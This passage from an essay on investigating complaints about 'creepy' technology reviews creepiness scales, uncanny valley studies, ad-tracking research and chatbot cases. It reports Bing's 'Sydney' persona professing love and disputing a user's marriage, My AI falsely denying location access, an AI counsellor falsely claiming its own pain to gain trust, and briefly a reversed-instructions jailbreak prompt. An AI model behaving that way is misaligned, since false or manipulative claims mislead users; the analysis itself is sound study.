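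ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, had the highest average score, 32.5. The other five robots averaged between 25 and 27.4, but the five raters' scores for a single robot differed by 7 to 14.5 points. With so few raters and so much disagreement, the order of those five robots means very little.

The raters also ranked the robots by creepiness without looking at their scores. For four of the five, the two rankings differed significantly. This could be because the scale has no statements about faces, eyes or movement. One rater said the creepiest thing any of the robots did was Pepper slowly hugging a child in a video, but Pepper's average score was only 26.5. Turner and colleagues also warn that a robot can seem harmless at first but have unethical practices built into its design, which the scale captures poorly.

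The same problem arises with voice assistants. Phinnemore and colleagues also used the technology scale, and the statement about wearing the system got the highest average of the eight statements for both the creepy assistant and the ordinary one. It's unclear what people had in mind when they answered it.

A researcher could drop that statement or replace "wearing" with "using", but the new version would need its own tests, and its scores couldn't be compared with published ones. Langer and König's statements all refer to "this situation", so they work for a chatbot conversation without changes.

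### Why a high score doesn't prove a violation or harm

Researchers have tested these scales against other questionnaires, and against devices or scenes they already expected to be creepy. Nobody has tested them against harm, so we don't know whether high-scoring products leak more data, cost people more money or manipulate them more often than low-scoring ones. A good way to test this would be for researchers to collect scores for a few hundred apps and have investigators who hadn't seen the scores look for harm in each one.

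Using these scales to show that creepiness tracks broken norms is partly circular. Two statements on the technology scale are about whether the designer had immoral intentions and whether the design is unethical. Someone who changes both answers from 1 to 7 adds 18 points, a third of the whole range, even if she feels no more uneasy. So if people give higher scores to products they consider improper, part of that correlation comes from including their opinion of the product's ethics in the score.

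This problem is worse with the voice assistant scale, because it includes deception, excessive data collection and social norms. The scale also includes accidental harm, so using it to show that people find harmful assistants creepy would also be circular.

Having an independent expert judge whether a norm was broken would help, because the researcher would no longer be comparing users' opinions with other opinions from the same users. But if the scores matched the expert's verdicts, this might only show that users are good at spotting unethical design, which is worth knowing but isn't evidence about unease. To study the feeling, it would be better to leave out the implied malice part or use Langer and König's scale. Their final version has less of this problem because one of the four statements they dropped was about not knowing whether one was being treated acceptably, although "shady"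 still hints at wrongdoing.

The scales may also pick up general disapproval. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the technology scale in a study of 225 people, each of whom saw either a self-driving car or a chat-based travel agent. Some saw the car make a risky turn, or saw the agent plan an expensive trip to London, Ontario, when asked for a cheap one to London. The less people thought the system acted on their values, the creepier they rated it (a correlation of −0.54). But planning a trip to the wrong London is incompetent rather than creepy, so some of the correlation may come from people rating a system as creepy because they thought it was bad. Hegemann and colleagues also point out that a system can consistently work against what its user values without seeming creepy.

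### One question, a full scale or the user's own words

Langer and König object that a single rating doesn't separate the feeling from the ambiguity and doesn't let researchers check whether several answers agree. The first objection is more serious, because researchers can still check whether a single rating is stable by asking the same people again later.

The single question "How creepy was this?" is enough for a company that wants to know which of two greetings bothers more people, or whether an update has made things worse, but the answers won't show what is wrong. The company should ask a random sample of users and use the same wording each time.

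A full scale is worth the trouble when researchers want to know how designs differ. If two chatbots get the same total, but one scores higher on ambiguity and the other on emotion, explaining the first one's behaviour might help, while the second may need to behave differently. Such comparisons need a fair number of people. One upset customer's score is of little use, as seen with the 37.5.

For an individual complaint, the user's own words are the best record. Langer and König asked everyone who watched their video to describe what had happened. Some people thought a hacker had frozen the computer to extort money, others thought someone was spying on the person's messages, and several Americans blamed the user for switching the computer off so quickly. Someone who suspected extortion could have had the same score as someone who suspected spying, but if the caller had been a real company's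 support line, the first would have needed proof of who was calling and the second an account of how the company knew.

Comments are slow to compare, and people who write well may get more attention than people who were more upset. A company with thousands of complaints could use a short rating to sort them and read the comments on the worst ones first.

### A record for each complaint

A useful record needs only four questions. The woman with the chatbot might answer them like this:

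| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What happened? | "I asked for quick dinners and it called me a newly separated parent." |
| What do you think the system knew, and how did it find out? | "That my partner moved out. I think it reads my texts." |
| How surprising was this, from 1 to 5? | 5 |
| How intrusive did it feel, from 1 to 5? | 4 |

Her second answer is wrong, since the chatbot inferred the information from her earlier requests. The answer is still useful because it shows that she doesn't know the chatbot remembers those requests. It also matters because someone who believes an app reads her texts has a much bigger worry than a tactless greeting. The company should save the chatbot's exact reply and its stored notes at the same time, before either changes.

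Surveys should ask about surprise and intrusiveness separately, as Monteiro and colleagues did in their study of ChatGPT users. A chatbot that remembers a nut allergy may surprise its user pleasantly, while a lender's request for bank statements can feel intrusive even to someone who expected it. Adding the two ratings together would hide this difference.

If someone complains about an inference, it helps to ask what surprised them. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) uses two questions: whether people would be surprised if a person who looked at their data could make the inference, and whether they are surprised that an app can. The woman might expect a friend who had seen both of her requests to guess that she had separated, but still be astonished that software did. If the friend's guess would also have surprised her, she probably hadn't realised how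 much her requests revealed.

None of the four questions contains the word "creepy" or "unethical", because the company already knows she called the chatbot creepy, and the investigation should establish whether it broke a norm. The company should also ask the last two questions to some users who received a personal remark and didn't complain, so it can compare their ratings with hers.

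## Tracing the reaction to human-likeness or inconsistency

Once a company has recorded a complaint, it can look for what caused the reaction. A chatbot can creep users out even if it knows nothing about them. It may seem too human or behave inconsistently, for example by changing its tone halfway through a conversation or denying something it has just done.

### The uncanny valley

The best-known idea about human-likeness comes from *The Uncanny Valley*, a 1970 Japanese essay by the roboticist Masahiro Mori that appeared in an authorised English translation in 2012. Mori pictured a graph of how our affinity for things changes as they resemble us more closely. We feel almost nothing for an industrial robot, which hardly looks like a person, but we like a toy robot with a face and legs much better. Affinity keeps rising with likeness until the thing is almost human, then drops below zero,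 into what Mori called the uncanny valley, and recovers only as the likeness becomes complete.

Mori's example of something near the bottom of the uncanny valley was a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints. It looks real until someone shakes it and feels a cold, limp grip. Mori thought movement made the effect stronger. A robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and its smile looked creepy when slowed to half speed.

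Mori suspected that the eerie feeling protects us from nearby dangers, such as corpses. If he was right, the feeling is a false alarm in his own example of a prosthetic hand, because the hand poses no danger to the person shaking it.

He offered no measurements, and *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) still found the evidence inconsistent. Stronger evidence came from a 2022 meta-analysis of 247 results, which found a large effect, according to MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*. But Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, who carried out the meta-analysis, say researchers still don't agree on what causes the effect or how to study it.

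### Mismatched features, unclear categories and minds

One explanation is that some of the thing's features look human and others don't, as when realistic eyes are set in unrealistic skin. This fits the prosthetic hand, and it is the explanation Kätsyri and colleagues found support for. MacDorman also cites an experiment in which people who saw humanlike robots for 50 milliseconds, too short a time to reflect on what a robot might be thinking, found them about as eerie as people who saw them for three seconds.

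A related theory is that we are very sensitive to how features are arranged, such as how far apart the eyes are. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, asked 136 people to rate ten kinds of things for eeriness and coldness, and compared the ratings with the predictions of nine types of theory. The theory about arrangement and a theory about unusual features each correctly predicted eight of the nine significant effects, and one about avoiding threats predicted seven, so the experiment didn't clearly favor one theory.

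People may also feel uneasy because they can't tell whether they are looking at a person or a machine. *Understanding the Uncanny* (2017) tested this separately from the effect of odd features, using robots and people that looked typical, atypical or hard to classify. Both the atypical and the ambiguous ones put participants off.

The explanation most relevant to chatbots is that machines unnerve us when they seem to have a mind and we think they shouldn't. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) split mind into agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel and sense). They suspected that machines are unnerving only when they seem to have experience.

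In the first experiment, 120 people watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, and others saw only the wiring at its back. In the second, 45 people read about a supercomputer that was either ordinary, able to plan or able to feel emotions such as fear. In the third, 44 people read about a man who was either normal, unable to plan or unable to feel. All the participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 to 5.

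| What people saw or read about | Average unease |
|---|---|
| Robot, wiring visible | 1.32 |
| Robot, face visible | 1.77 |
| Ordinary supercomputer | 1.22 |
| Supercomputer that can plan | 1.36 |
| Supercomputer that can feel | 3.27 |
| Normal man | 1.88 |
| Man who can't plan | 1.98 |
| Man who can't feel | 2.88 |

The results fit their theory well. People who saw Kaspar's face also thought Kaspar was more capable of feeling, but not of planning. The supercomputer had no face, so its looks can't explain the jump to 3.27.

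This counts against using creepiness as a warning. A computer that carries out its own plans could do far more damage than one that feels hunger, but people were hardly more uneasy about it than about an ordinary computer. However, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found that people rated robots that could plan as eerier than robots described as mere tools, and robots that could feel as eerier still.

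Gray and Wegner's participants had only a written description of the supercomputer, which may have exaggerated the effect. In a 2024 meta-regression, MacDorman pooled earlier studies and tested which of their features went with stronger effects. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), MacDorman found that a robot's appearance often affected eeriness more than the feelings researchers attributed to it did, and that describing those feelings made almost no difference when people could also see the robot.

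So perceived mind probably isn't the main cause of the uncanny valley for robots with faces, though MacDorman thinks it may intensify the effect. Gray and Wegner themselves point out that monkeys show the effect too, which suggests it doesn't always depend on ideas about minds. But most chatbots don't have a face, and the meta-regression results were more compatible with a role for perceived mind in AI without a body.

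### Chatbots that claim to have feelings

Gray and Wegner predicted in 2012 that people might find a sophisticated chatbot unnerving if it conveyed emotions. People still see less capacity to feel than to plan and act in AI systems, according to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), so they don't expect a chatbot to claim to be sad.

Researchers disagree about whether unease about chatbots is an example of the uncanny valley. In *The uncanny valley, explained* (Mesa, 2023), MacDorman says it isn't, because the valley is a visceral, automatic reaction and a conversation with a chatbot involves thinking. Dawid Ratajczyk says any artificial agent can set it off, and points to a study in which text chatbots seemed less creepy than ones with a humanlike avatar. Someone investigating a complaint doesn't need to settle whether the term applies, but if the chatbot has an avatar, it makes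 sense to look at it early, because appearance was the main influence on eeriness in Ratajczyk's doctoral thesis.

The reaction also depends on who people think is speaking. Jang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found sympathetic virtual characters eerier when they thought an AI was controlling them rather than a person, even though the characters seemed equally human and attractive in both cases.

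In their own experiment, 193 Korean students had a short, scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure. One version of Cure presented its material as plain facts. A second described a painful experience that someone else had told it about, and a third claimed the experience and the hurt as its own. Cure's picture was either a faceless machine or a photograph of a woman. The students then rated how close they felt to Cure, from 1 to 7.

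| Cure's picture | Facts only | Someone else's painful experience | "Its own" painful experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faceless machine | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Photograph of a woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

With the machine picture, closeness rose and then fell when Cure claimed to have been hurt itself. Jang and colleagues call this pattern "uncanny valley-like", but they didn't measure eeriness or test Cure without a picture, which is how most people meet a chatbot. They also excluded 21 students, all from the group that scored 4.21, because an unusual number of responses had arrived within a short period and the students differed from the rest of the sample. The peak therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

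The bottom row is more troubling. Cure had never been hurt, so its claim was equally false with either picture. With the photograph, students trusted Cure's abilities more when it made the claim (4.26) than when it kept to facts (3.19). The claim brought no such gain with the faceless machine. If the students' cooler response to the machine was a kind of unease, it tracked a real problem, and a stock photo was enough to remove that unease.

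### Erratic tone: Bing and "Sydney"

Inconsistency can unsettle people even when a system doesn't seem especially human. It comes in three forms: an erratic tone or persona, factual errors, and statements that contradict what the system does.

The most famous case of an erratic persona dates from February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had a long conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. In Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's account, Roose asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of ourselves that we hide. The chatbot started listing destructive acts, such as hacking into computers, but the list suddenly disappeared and a bland apology took its place. The chatbot also wrote that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. When Roose replied that he was happily married, it insisted that he wasn't. He tried to change the subject by asking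 what films it liked, and it asked which ones he wanted to watch with it. Roose wrote afterwards that he had trouble sleeping.

Roose's unease was partly justified, because Microsoft didn't have its product under control. The company had built a search assistant, which wasn't meant to make romantic advances to users. It acknowledged that very long sessions could push the chatbot out of its intended tone, and soon limited session length. There was also some risk of harm. Roose knew that the chatbot was only predicting plausible replies, but a lonelier user might have taken what it said about their marriage seriously.

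The conversation doesn't show that Bing had a hidden self. Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot, and Roose prompted the dark wishes by asking about a shadow self. A language model writes text that plausibly continues a conversation, and that question invites an answer about forbidden desires.

Kjeldgaard-Christiansen gives a clearer example of the same thing. The software engineer Michael Bromley got ChatGPT to write that it wanted to bring about humanity's downfall, but only by asking for a diary entry that began with its instructions having been reversed. People can prompt a chatbot to play almost any character, including characters that contradict each other, so one dark character is very weak evidence of a hidden self. Still, a transcript can't rule out that Bromley's prompt uncovered the desire rather than created it.

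Some of these confessions can be checked. In a chat log that The Verge published, Bing claimed to have watched its developers through their webcams. Microsoft's engineers could check their records to see whether it had access to any webcams, but asking the chatbot again would only produce more text.

Roose hadn't asked for a declaration of love, and later research suggests how a chatbot might drift into making one. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues recorded the activity inside several language models as they played different characters, and found a direction in it that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. Models tended to move away from that role when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. Roose's questions were largely of the second kind. Lu and colleagues studied other, later models,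 so their work offers a likely explanation of Bing's behaviour but can't confirm it.

Training can also shift a model's persona before anyone uses it. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) found similar internal directions for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Further training could move a model along these directions unintentionally. So if complaints about a chatbot's tone suddenly increase, the company should check whether it has recently updated the model.

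### Factual errors: the hotel chatbots

If creepiness comes from disrupted mentalisation, a factual error such as a wrong room rate shouldn't cause it.

Babak Taheri and colleagues surveyed 340 British adults who had booked hotels through chatbots. Texas A&M's *Research finds hotel booking chatbots can 'creep out' customers* reports that they linked three flaws in the chatbots to creepiness, most strongly inaccuracy. Inaccuracy's path coefficient was more than four times that of "incredibility", which is roughly the impression that the chatbot is being deceptive.

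A path coefficient measures how strongly one thing predicts another in a statistical model, so this one doesn't mean that a wrong price creeped people out four times as much as a lie. The study was also a survey, so people who already disliked their chatbot may have remembered more of its mistakes. A stronger test would randomly assign people to make the same booking with either an accurate or an inaccurate chatbot.

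When a chatbot said at the start that it was an AI, its inaccuracy caused less discomfort. According to the researchers, users were then more likely to blame the limits of the technology than deliberate deception. This partly supports the theory about minds, because a wrong price may be creepy when it looks like a trick. But disclosure also strengthened the link between incredibility and creepiness, apparently because users who knew they were dealing with a machine were more alert to deception. Disclosure may therefore help a chatbot that makes honest mistakes but do little for one that dodges questions.

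If disclosure calms users down while the errors continue, the company will get fewer complaints about a product that is just as bad. Users also can't be creeped out by mistakes they don't notice. Someone who reads a confidently worded but wrong account of a cancellation policy may feel comfortable until the hotel charges them.

### Contradictory statements: Snapchat's My AI

In April 2023, Snapchat gave all its users a chatbot called My AI. Some asked whether it knew where they were, and it replied that it had no access to their location. When they then asked for the nearest branch of a restaurant chain, it gave them the right one. Many posted the exchanges online, understandably alarmed. Users could disprove this claim themselves with a single message, unlike Bing's webcam story.

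Snap, the company behind the app, said that My AI didn't collect any new location data. It could use a user's location only if the user had already shared it with Snapchat, which many people had done for features such as the map of their friends. Snap also updated the chatbot to make its answers about location clearer.

If that account is right, the users who suspected secret tracking were wrong about how the chatbot got their location, but right that its denial was false. The denial would have been deceitful only if someone at Snap had wanted users to believe it, and no evidence of this has emerged. It was more likely an error. The language model probably had no accurate description of what the rest of the app could give it, so it produced the sort of answer chatbots usually give. Snap also disclosed the chatbot's access to location poorly, since someone who allows an app to put them on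 a map for friends wouldn't necessarily expect a chatbot to use the same permission.

The lack of intent matters when deciding how to treat Snap, but it made little difference to users at the time. A teenager who believed the denial might have told My AI things they would have kept from a system that had data on where they lived. Users who felt creeped out had noticed that something was wrong. Those who got the denial and never mentioned restaurants had no reason to feel uneasy, although the chatbot had misled them in the same way.

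### Telling the three forms apart

Suppose the woman whose chatbot guessed at her separation asks how it knew, and it replies that it keeps no record of earlier conversations. The reply could be a one-off oddity, a mistake about how the product works, or a denial of something the system was doing while it replied. Three checks can distinguish them.

The investigator should start by repeating the prompt with the same settings and preceding conversation. A few attempts won't be enough, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a strange reply turns up in 1 of every 20 runs, ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 runs. A company that tries three times and sees nothing odd hasn't shown that the user made it up. The investigator should also try the prompt in a new conversation. If the strange reply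 appears only at the end of a long conversation, the persona has probably drifted, as Bing's seems to have done.

Then the investigator should check the chatbot's claims against another source, such as the hotel's own price list. If the chatbot gives the same wrong price every time, it may be using an outdated list, which someone can replace. If the price changes from one run to the next, the model is probably generating a price without looking it up, and a new list won't help unless the chatbot uses it.

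The last step is to check what data the system had. The investigator needs the app's permissions, the stored notes and a record of everything the model received with the user's message, because the chatbot's own account is what is in doubt. It also helps to remove the data and ask again. If someone turns off location access and the chatbot still names the nearest restaurant, it must be getting the location some other way, perhaps from the phone's internet address or something the user typed earlier.

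In the woman's case, the record would include the notes on her earlier requests, so the chatbot's denial was false, whether or not anyone meant to mislead her. The company should tell her that first, because she may be relying on the denial when she decides what to type next.

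## Tracing the reaction to tracking and targeted advertising

For a decade before Bing and My AI unsettled people with what they wrote, most complaints about creepy technology concerned what companies knew about people. Researchers studied this reaction in advertising and phone apps, where systems already tailored their output to individual users.

Much of this work concerns behavioural advertising. An ad network supplies advertisements to many unrelated websites. When someone visits one of them, the network stores a small file called a cookie in the visitor's browser. The cookie lets the network recognise that browser on other sites and build a profile of its user's interests. Someone who looks at sofas in the evening may then see advertisements for sofas on a news site the next morning.

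### "Creepy but clever"

For *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy*, Ur, Leon and colleagues (2012) interviewed 48 people from the Pittsburgh area, none of whom had a degree or job in computing. Partway through each half-hour interview, the researchers played a seven-minute video explaining how the tracking worked.

Before the video, 31 of the 48 interviewees said ads that matched their interests were useful. After it, 41 mentioned privacy when the interviewer asked about the downsides. When asked for an overall view, eight were mostly positive, 19 were negative and 21 had mixed feelings, including one who called the practice "creepy but clever".

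The video probably prompted much of the reaction. One woman said she had never really noticed the tracking, but that it was creepy "when you think about it". Without the video, she would have had nothing to report. Asking people about downsides also encourages them to find some, so 41 out of 48 isn't the share of people who felt uneasy while browsing.

Many interviewees also had false beliefs about tracking. More than half (26) thought cookies could collect their name and address, and some feared for their credit card details. Industry guidelines at the time prohibited companies from adding identifying details to existing browsing profiles without consent, so Ur and colleagues think some of the worst fears were unfounded. But they note that websites had leaked data to advertisers, which gave people some reason to worry.

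But the interviewees were right that companies were tracking people without effectively telling them. The advertising industry had introduced an icon to mark targeted ads, and 41 of the 48 didn't recognise either version of it. Even when they saw it next to an ad, only five thought it was there to inform consumers, while ten thought it meant businesses could advertise in that spot.

Their answers also depended on the setting. Nobody would allow data collection in all six situations they were given, and only five people would refuse it in all of them. Most would allow it while reading the news, but very few would while looking up treatments for a friend's sexually transmitted disease. The tracking was the same each time, so this is roughly what contextual integrity predicts.

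Participants could tell which information was sensitive, but they were worse at judging companies and had little idea what each one did with that information. Thirty-seven of the 48 would let Google collect their browsing data, often because they liked its other products. Several mistook 24/7 Real Media, an ad network, for a music shop.

### Apps that people kept

Phone apps made the same problem more personal. For *Leakiness and Creepiness in App Space*, Shklovski, Mainwaring and colleagues interviewed 13 Android users in Iceland and Denmark in February 2013. They asked each person to install Fruit Ninja, a fruit-slicing game, and then went through the permissions the person had just granted. The game could read the phone's number and the number at the other end of a call, and could detect which other apps were in use.

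The interviewees were unpleasantly surprised, and one described feeling "deceived". Three weeks later, seven of the 13 had deleted an app, but it was usually Fruit Ninja, which they hadn't chosen themselves. Nine said they used their phones as before but felt less comfortable doing so.

Shklovski and colleagues also ran an online survey, which 187 people completed. Each person saw either Fruit Ninja or a flashlight app, along with a list of the app's permissions and the companies that received its data. Afterward, 89 people wrote a comment about the data sharing, and the researchers classed 50 of these comments as calling it disturbing or creepy. Another 14 people said that users simply have to comply, and only two said they didn't care.

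The survey doesn't show that 56% of users find apps creepy. The 50 comments came from 27% of the people who completed it. More than half wrote nothing, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to comment. Most respondents had also volunteered through the researchers' Facebook contacts or university mailing lists.

The unease sometimes affected what people did. About 57% of respondents said they had deleted an app over privacy concerns, and about 62% had abandoned an installation. So the feeling had some use as a warning, although people were much less willing to act on it when they wanted the app.

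### Gut feeling and second thoughts

People can also seem to contradict themselves within a single interview. Chanda Phelan, Cliff Lampe and Paul Resnick found this when they talked to undergraduates about online data collection. *Users feel both creeped out, unworried over online privacy* (2016), an article from the University of Michigan's School of Information, reports on their study, "It's Creepy, But It Doesn't Bother Me".

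Phelan and her colleagues explain the contradiction by distinguishing intuitive concern, which is a gut feeling, from considered concern, which comes from weighing risks and benefits. Someone may install an app without hesitation, then become worried when an interviewer asks about it and they think it through. Or a student may feel suddenly uneasy about an advertisement, decide that the risk is small, and carry on while still finding it creepy.

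People who call something creepy are usually reporting a gut feeling. The woman with the chatbot had only just read the greeting when she typed "that's creepy". If the company told her a week later what the chatbot had stored, she might decide she could live with it, or she might become far more worried. Her later judgment would be worth recording alongside her first reaction, but it shouldn't replace it. People can weigh risks badly, especially when they don't know what a company has done with their data.

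The distinction is plausible, but it came from interpreting interviews. Researchers could test it by asking half of a group for a rating immediately and the other half after giving them time and facts, then checking which ratings better predicted what people did.

### When companies reveal why an ad appeared

Interviews show that people dislike some uses of their data, but they can't easily show whether that dislike follows norms about how information should move. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) tested this more directly by measuring how well ads work when people learn why they are seeing them.

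They suggest that people bring rules from everyday life to the internet. You might object if a friend passed on something you had told him. You might also object if he guessed out loud that you were trying to lose weight, even if he was right and you would have told him anyway.

Kim and colleagues listed 30 ways companies choose ads and asked 149 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that Facebook should use each one. People were more accepting of information from Facebook itself (an average of 4.58) than from other websites (3.05), and of facts they had stated (4.08) than of facts Facebook had inferred (3.11).

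Inferences scored almost as badly as tracking on other websites, even though most of the inferences on the list, such as a user's age or sexual orientation, came from the person's activity on Facebook itself. A chatbot company therefore shouldn't assume that users will accept an inference just because the data never left the company.

One experiment then tested whether breaking these norms changed how people responded to an ad. In it, 449 people browsed a page of films and then saw a supposedly personalized ad for a fictional online bookshop. For one group, the films were part of the survey, and a note beside the ad said it was based on their clicks there. A second group opened the same page as an outside website, and their note said the ad was based on clicks on a third-party site. A third group saw no note.

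In another experiment, 348 people filled in a short profile and saw an ad for an online art gallery. Some also saw a note saying that the ad was based either on information they had stated or on information the company had inferred. In both experiments, people rated from 1 to 7 how interested they were in visiting the shop and buying from it.

| Note beside the ad | Interest in the shop |
|---|---|
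| Bookshop, no note | 3.87 |
| Bookshop, clicks on this site | 3.56 |
| Bookshop, clicks on another site | 2.83 |
| Gallery, no note | 2.96 |
| Gallery, information you stated | 3.10 |
| Gallery, information we inferred | 2.52 |

Notes about acceptable practices made no statistically significant difference compared with no note. The other two notes reduced interest.

This is good evidence that people respond to broken norms. Other groups had rated same-site tracking as more acceptable than tracking on another site (4.92 versus 3.07). Since those groups didn't rate the shop, this avoids the circularity of the creepiness scales. People in a separate test expected the ad to suit them equally well in both cases (4.55 and 4.53), so the reaction didn't come from expecting tracking on another site to produce worse recommendations.

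Half of the group without a note had also browsed the films on the outside site, so their ad could have been based on the same practice that put others off. Kim and colleagues report only one average for the whole group, but at 3.87 it was the highest of the three groups. If tracking on another site breaks a norm, an advertiser who doesn't disclose it still breaks that norm but loses fewer customers.

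An important gap in these experiments is that no participants rated creepiness. Kim and colleagues asked whether privacy or personalisation mattered more when judging the ad, and people who learned of tracking on another site leaned further towards privacy than those who learned of same-site tracking (7.47 against 6.75 out of 10). That fits with discomfort, but someone who dislikes tracking without feeling uneasy could give the same answer.

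The gallery experiment also mixes a broken norm with uncertainty. "Information that we inferred about you" leaves out what the company inferred, which could be anything from an age group to a sexual orientation. People may have lost interest because the company made an inference about them, or because they couldn't tell how much it knew. Telling half of them what was inferred would help separate these explanations.

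The difference between the groups is clear, but a company could infer very little from one customer's low interest. If the bookshop ratings roughly followed a bell curve, someone who learned of tracking on another site would be less interested than someone who learned of same-site tracking only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

### Real ads and real clicks

Kim and colleagues then studied real ads by asking Facebook users to open the "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanation for the first ad in their feed, and 414 succeeded. The more acceptable the practices described in the explanation, the more interested people were in the product, but only if they had a moderate amount of trust in Facebook. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because people saw different ads, and companies that use acceptable methods might also sell more appealing products.

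The researchers ran the last two studies with websites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points. Over two weeks in 2017, 9,079 users of one site saw a list of products headed either "Recommended" or "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". The longer heading raised the average propensity to click from 0.09 to 0.10, and people spent about two seconds longer on the recommended products' pages. On another site, with 1,862 users, the heading "Recommended based on what you've shared with us" raised the average propensity to click from 0.08 to 0.12.

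The field studies observed real customers, but both headings disclosed practices that people generally accept. No visitor learned that the site had used data from elsewhere or made an inference. So these studies suggest that disclosing an acceptable practice can help a company that people already trust. The evidence that disclosing an unacceptable one drives people away still comes from what people said in surveys.

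### Still creepy in 2021

By the time people had lived with tracking apps for a decade, researchers were asking why they put up with them. Seberger, Shklovski and colleagues (2022), in *Still Creepy After All These Years*, asked 751 Americans to imagine using Remember Music, an app that identifies songs. In the basic version, the app also showed targeted ads. The other versions added one of these events:

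- The app recommended songs that people nearby were playing, which revealed that it used location data.
- It displayed the user's listening history on social media, including graphic images that the user didn't want family or colleagues to see.
- It announced a concert by an artist the user had discussed with a partner but never searched for in the app, as if the phone had been listening.

Each event came in two versions, one with a relevant privacy setting and one without. Participants then rated the app on several questions, including whether it was creepy and whether they would keep using it.

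All three events made the app seem creepier. The location and social media versions also made people less willing to continue, but the concert version had no clear effect on willingness. In a statistical model that took other answers into account, people who felt more discomfort were less willing to continue in the location version (standardised coefficient −0.20) and the social media version (−0.30), but discomfort made almost no difference in the concert version (−0.07).

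This makes cancellations a questionable measure of creepiness. The concert announcement is the closest of the three to an unclear threat, since the user can't tell how the app knew, yet discomfort influenced people's plans least in that case. That result still fits McAndrew and Koehnke's description of someone who stays near an odd stranger and keeps watching.

The strongest predictor in every version was whether people thought they understood what the app did with their data (0.47 to 0.49), and they didn't have to be right. Someone who wrongly believes that an app keeps its recordings on the phone may be more willing to use it than someone who correctly suspects that it doesn't.

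Seberger and colleagues conclude that discomfort has become a normal part of using apps. Their survey can't establish this, because they questioned people only once, about a fictional app called Remember Music. Participants had never come to depend on the app, and they could say they would leave without giving anything up. The researchers point out that normalisation happens over long periods and that studies following people over time would help.

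Some of the discomfort may also be unwarranted. Irina Shklovski, who worked on both app studies, says in a University of Copenhagen article (2022) that users may feel it even when "objectively everything is fine", for example because a technical safeguard already prevents misuse. Getting used to such an app would be an improvement.

### A silenced alarm or a fair deal?

People may keep using apps that disturb them because repeated exposure has dulled a justified worry. Or they may have thought it over and decided that the app is worth it, in which case the remaining unease is only what Phelan calls intuitive concern.

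Shklovski and colleagues lean towards the darker view and compare their participants' resignation to learned helplessness. In the original experiment, dogs that had received electric shocks they couldn't escape later sat through shocks they could have stopped. *What Can I Really Do?* (Hargittai and Marwick, 2016) offers a related explanation, online apathy, based on focus groups with young adults.

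Many people in the early studies were badly mistaken about what companies collected, which counts against the idea that they had weighed up the deal beforehand. But once Shklovski's interviewees had learned more, they mostly got rid of a game they didn't want and kept the apps they enjoyed, which looks a lot like weighing benefits against drawbacks.

The nine who felt less comfortable but changed nothing don't fit the idea of a silenced alarm very well either, because they still felt the discomfort but had stopped acting on it. Strictly, habituation means that the feeling itself fades, and three weeks after a lecture on app permissions is too soon to look for that.

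Better evidence would come from following new users of an app for a year or so, with their consent:

| What researchers could do | If exposure has silenced the alarm | If users have weighed and accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing and keep asking about unease | It fades, even if users learn nothing new | It changes mainly when they learn about risks or benefits |
| Tell half of them about a real risk they hadn't known of | They carry on much as before | Some of them leave or share less |
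| Ask everyone what the app collects | Answers are often vague or wrong | Answers are roughly right |

The second test is the most useful, particularly if another group learns about a real safeguard, because people who have made a judgment should respond to both good and bad news. Including apps with proper practices would also help distinguish alarm that fades for every app from alarm that fades only where there is nothing to worry about.

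If the alarm does fade, a company can learn less from a lack of complaints. Suppose that when a kind of tracking is new, 40% of violations and 20% of proper uses lead to a complaint, and that a few years later these figures have fallen to 10% and 5%. A complaint is still twice as likely after a violation as after a proper use, so each one deserves as much attention as before. But the company now hears about only one violation in ten, down from four in ten.

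The absence of a complaint also becomes less reassuring. At the start, 60% of violations and 80% of proper uses draw no complaint, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.75. Later the figures are 90% and 95%, and the ratio rises to about 0.95, which makes silence almost useless as evidence of whether the company has broken a norm.

If users have accepted the practice, a fall in complaints could be good news. What people reasonably expect of a company can change, and tracking that was a violation in 2012 might not be one now, provided that people understand it and could have refused. Falling complaints could therefore reflect either an improvement or a growing number of cases where people don't react to a real risk.

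### Comfort, clicks and money

All five studies measured how people felt, what they clicked on, or what they said they would do. None measured whether tracking had cost anyone money, exposed a secret or led to worse treatment. Several of Shklovski's interviewees said they had relaxed because nothing bad had happened to them, but they probably would not have known if a company had used their data to charge them more.

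Clicks don't show whether people benefited. On the larger loyalty site, the explanation led people to spend more on the recommended products, but Kim and colleagues didn't ask whether they had found things they liked or used up points on things they didn't need.

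## Tracing the reaction to a chatbot's memory and inferences

Chatbot users type in information about themselves, often including their reasons and worries, so a chatbot company doesn't have to track them across the web as an advertising network does. When a user complains that a chatbot knows too much, an investigator therefore needs to establish whether it repeated something she had told it or inferred something she hadn't. The evidence so far is thin, but it suggests that people mind inference more than repetition.

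### What a language model can work out

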